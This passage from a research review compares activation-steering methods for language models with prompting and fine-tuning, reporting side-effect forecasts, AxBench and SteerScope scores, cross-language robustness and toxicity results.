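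An earlier version of the paper reports that gating the edit, as CAST does, usually reduced side effects compared with running the same methods without the KL check. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the harmless instructions used to set the gate's threshold.

#### Measuring 67 behaviours and forecasting the side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives the most detailed account of these interactions. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, and built a difference-in-means vector for each on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers tested each of these vectors on 96 prompts, at five strengths that kept the text coherent. A larger model then scored every answer from 1 to 4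 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made the model either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation changed accordingly.

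Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant reached 23%. One reason is that the effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences.

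The researchers therefore built a forecast from about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model:

1. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ on activations in a later layer to predict how strongly an answer shows the behaviour.
2. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those in the layer where the steering vector goes in.
3. Forecast the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as $(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$.

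Suppose the vector is $(1, 0)$, the matrix maps it to $(0.6, -0.4)$ at the later layer, and the probe is $(0.5, 1)$. The forecast is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the behaviour should weaken. Comparing the vector with the probe directly would give $+0.5$, which has the wrong sign.

For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking side effects by size and sign together. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, whereas measurements on two separate sets of prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. This evaluation covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the researchers' probes could detect well. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but it is too inaccurate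 to replace the tests. The judge's scores are also uncertain, since human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours.

### One strength for every situation

A deployed model would normally use the same steering strength for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes a strength for each method using held-out questions, then tests whether the method changes the target behaviour, preserves accuracy on four general tests including MMLU, and still works on altered prompts.

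Ding and colleagues give combined verdicts for CAA and ITI on four models, for one behaviour. None of the eight combinations met all three requirements. CAA preserved general accuracy well enough on every model, but ITI didn't on any. However, they chose the steering strength with the largest effect on behaviour, without limiting damage at that stage. ITI might have passed at a lower strength, and they acknowledge that testing a single strength doesn't show the full trade-off.

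The robustness results are also hard to interpret. On questions about hallucination, ITI raised Llama 2 7B Chat's average probability of the intended answer from 0.59 to 0.83. When the researchers encoded the prompts in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, the probability fell to 0.48. With CAA it fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Ding and colleagues conclude that the steering is brittle, but the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Nearly all the Base64 results, for every model and both methods, are close to 0.5, the result expected from guessing between two options. Milder changes, such as giving the model a role to play, had mixed effects and sometimes strengthened the steering.

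### Steering against prompting on 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether steering could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at making a model write about a chosen concept. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean

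$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. Fluent text that ignores the instruction gets nothing, and neither does a mass of related words that nobody could read. This makes the test much harder to pass by damaging the model than a toxicity test is.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The scores below are averages over the two layers or, for methods that don't use a single layer, over the same two lists of concepts.

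| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

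Difference-in-means steering scored about a third as high as prompting on the smaller model and less than a quarter as high on the larger one. Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction, whichever method Wu and colleagues used.

The training examples were unpaired. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, and the model to be steered wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions. The difference in means therefore includes the difference between the two models' styles as well as the concept.

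Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's evaluation of sparse autoencoders was unfair. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into a large number of features, which researchers then try to name. They named the features using labelled forum posts and tuned the strength separately for each one. This brought steering on Gemma 2 9B close to LoRA's score in AxBench, but prompting was still ahead. They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with such features as "*controlled* damage". Because they kept only the features that best matched a label, their result shows that some concepts are easy to steer this way, which is less than AxBench requires.

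### Twenty-three methods and fifteen measures

AxBench included only two kinds of side effect, lost relevance and lost fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, extended the comparison with a test suite called SteerScope. It covers 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, again on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 15 measures are:

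- presence of the concept in the answer;
- eleven measures of side effects, which are relevance, fluency, MMLU, school-level mathematics, language understanding, the ability to follow precise instructions, TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias and two of how the model handles harmful and harmless requests;
- the share of the steering effect that survives in other languages;
- two measures of how much the result depends on the number and choice of training examples.

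Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the eleven results. For example, a fall in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.2. If nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.018. Because the average can hide a severe loss on one measure, they also report each measure separately.

No activation steering method, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite side effect. The strongest alternative to prompting was A-PSR, which learns to reproduce the effect of a prompt by editing activations in every layer. At its best overall strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

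The result doesn't depend much on the equal weighting. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures and checked whether any method beat prompting on both the concept score and the composite. Prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of the draws on each model. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on the small model and 92% on the large one.

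Some users might still prefer A-PSR, which has a stronger effect but larger side effects. The table shows results for 50 concepts with English prompts. Each cell gives the gain in concept score and the losses in relevance and fluency, all on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 / 0.11 / 0.01 | 1.08 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 / 0.30 / 0.02 | 1.45 / 0.51 / −0.03 |
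| A-PSR | 1.31 / 0.48 / 0.07 | 1.41 / 0.20 / 0.10 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.19 / 0.11 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.34 / 0.16 | 1.25 / 0.44 / 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.32 / 0.21 | 1.24 / 0.91 / 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.14 |
| Random direction | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.03 |

On the small model, steering with the difference in means raised the concept score, but relevance and fluency each fell by almost as much. Prompting raised the concept score three times as much and lowered relevance and fluency far less.

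The wording of the prompt mattered too. The fixed prompt told the model to mention the concept even if it was unrelated to the question, and the large model followed this instruction but gave less relevant answers. Answers steered with A-PSR expressed the concept almost as strongly as those produced with this prompt and lost less than half as much relevance. If Yang and colleagues had used only AxBench's overall score, A-PSR would have beaten both prompts on both models.

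At low strength, some steering vectors raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU accuracy, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, which may also help explain why ITI raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score.

#### Other languages

Yang and colleagues then kept each method's strength fixed and gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concepts usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but the side effects grew. For the difference in means on Gemma 2 2B, the gain in concept score stayed at 0.31, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. This method kept only 46% of its improvement in overall score, while prompting kept 100% and A-PSR kept 92%.

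The losses were smaller on the larger model, where the difference in means kept 88% of its improvement, prompting 95% and A-PSR 96%. A developer who tests a steering vector only in English could therefore miss much of the harm, at least on small models.

#### Few examples

The difference in means kept a relatively large share of its effect on Gemma 2 9B when the researchers cut the training set from 144 examples to a handful. A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full effect. HyperSteer also did well with few examples, but it starts from a network already trained to produce steering vectors from descriptions.

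A percentage of a method's full effect can look high even when that effect is small. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, the difference in means improved the large model's overall score by 0.21, while A-PSR improved it by 0.91 and prompting, which needs no examples, by 1.06. On the small model, the difference in means improved the score by only 0.03, less than the 0.04 by which its result typically varied from one set of 24 examples to another.

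### Does the result carry over to unpaired data and toxicity?

SteerScope's training data consist of 72 matched pairs of answers per concept, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. Pairing doesn't seem to explain the result, because AxBench found a similar one with unpaired examples. In AxBench, the difference in means at layer 20 scored 0.18 on the small model and 0.32 on the large one. In SteerScope, it improved the overall score by 0.22 and 0.35. Prompting did much better in both studies, scoring 0.73 and 1.08 in AxBench and improving the overall score by 0.84 and 1.03 in SteerScope. This comparison is rough because the studies also used different concepts and chose the steering strength differently.

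The choice of methods is a bigger limitation. Neither study tested ITI, AurA, Linear-AcT, LinEAS or DSAS, so the evidence against steering comes largely from other methods. Most of SteerScope's methods also edited a single layer, which may have weakened their results. A version of A-PSR restricted to one layer gained 0.78 on the small model instead of 1.31 and lost more relevance and fluency. AUSteer had reduced toxicity on Llama 2 7B Chat but had practically no effect on concepts in SteerScope, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the other.

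Results for toxicity point the other way. In the LinEAS comparison, steering clearly reduced toxicity, while a one-line prompt did little or made it worse. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The models. Rodríguez and colleagues apparently used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Such a model may treat a request as just more text to continue. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because prompts also did much less than AurA on the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B, though that is an early and fairly weak model.
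- The prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues tried a single sentence. On Gemma 2 2B, switching from SteerScope's fixed sentence to a prompt written for the concept raised the gain from 0.77 to 0.96 and cut the loss of relevance by almost two thirds.
- The task. A request to mention football tells the model what to write. A request for non-toxic text says only what to avoid, and the abusive opening that follows still pulls the model towards an abusive continuation.
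- The score. Edits that disrupt the model look better in a toxicity test than in a concept test that also scores fluency.

Nobody seems to have varied these one at a time. A useful experiment would give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same carefully written prompt against toxicity, then compare both with LinEAS at equal relevance and fluency. For now, SteerScope's result is good evidence that developers should try a prompt first when they want an instruction-tuned model to add something to its answers, but much weaker evidence about removing toxicity from a base model.

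### The case for steering

Yang and colleagues still consider steering useful, mainly because its strength is adjustable. Each of their prompts gives one fixed result, whereas a developer can strengthen a steering vector until the effect is large enough, or weaken it until the damage is acceptable. A developer could also reword a prompt to ask for more or less of something, but the outcome is harder to predict, and Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

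Developers can also combine steering with prompting, but using ITI with example questions, or AurA with helpful instructions, brought only small gains over the better single method. The benefit is clearer when the prompt itself asks for the unwanted behavior, since AurA roughly halved toxicity under instructions to be rude.

Not every steering method does as poorly as simple averages. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as much as the difference in means, and in SteerScope the methods that learn their edit by gradient descent generally had the better trade-offs. Training doesn't always improve results, since in AxBench the linear probe and a vector trained only to make the positive examples more likely both did worse than the difference in means. The more successful methods are also less convenient because they take longer to fit, and Wu and colleagues even classed LoReFT as fine-tuning,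 while Yang and colleagues counted it as steering. A-PSR also learns from a prompt, so it would probably be of little use where prompting has little effect.
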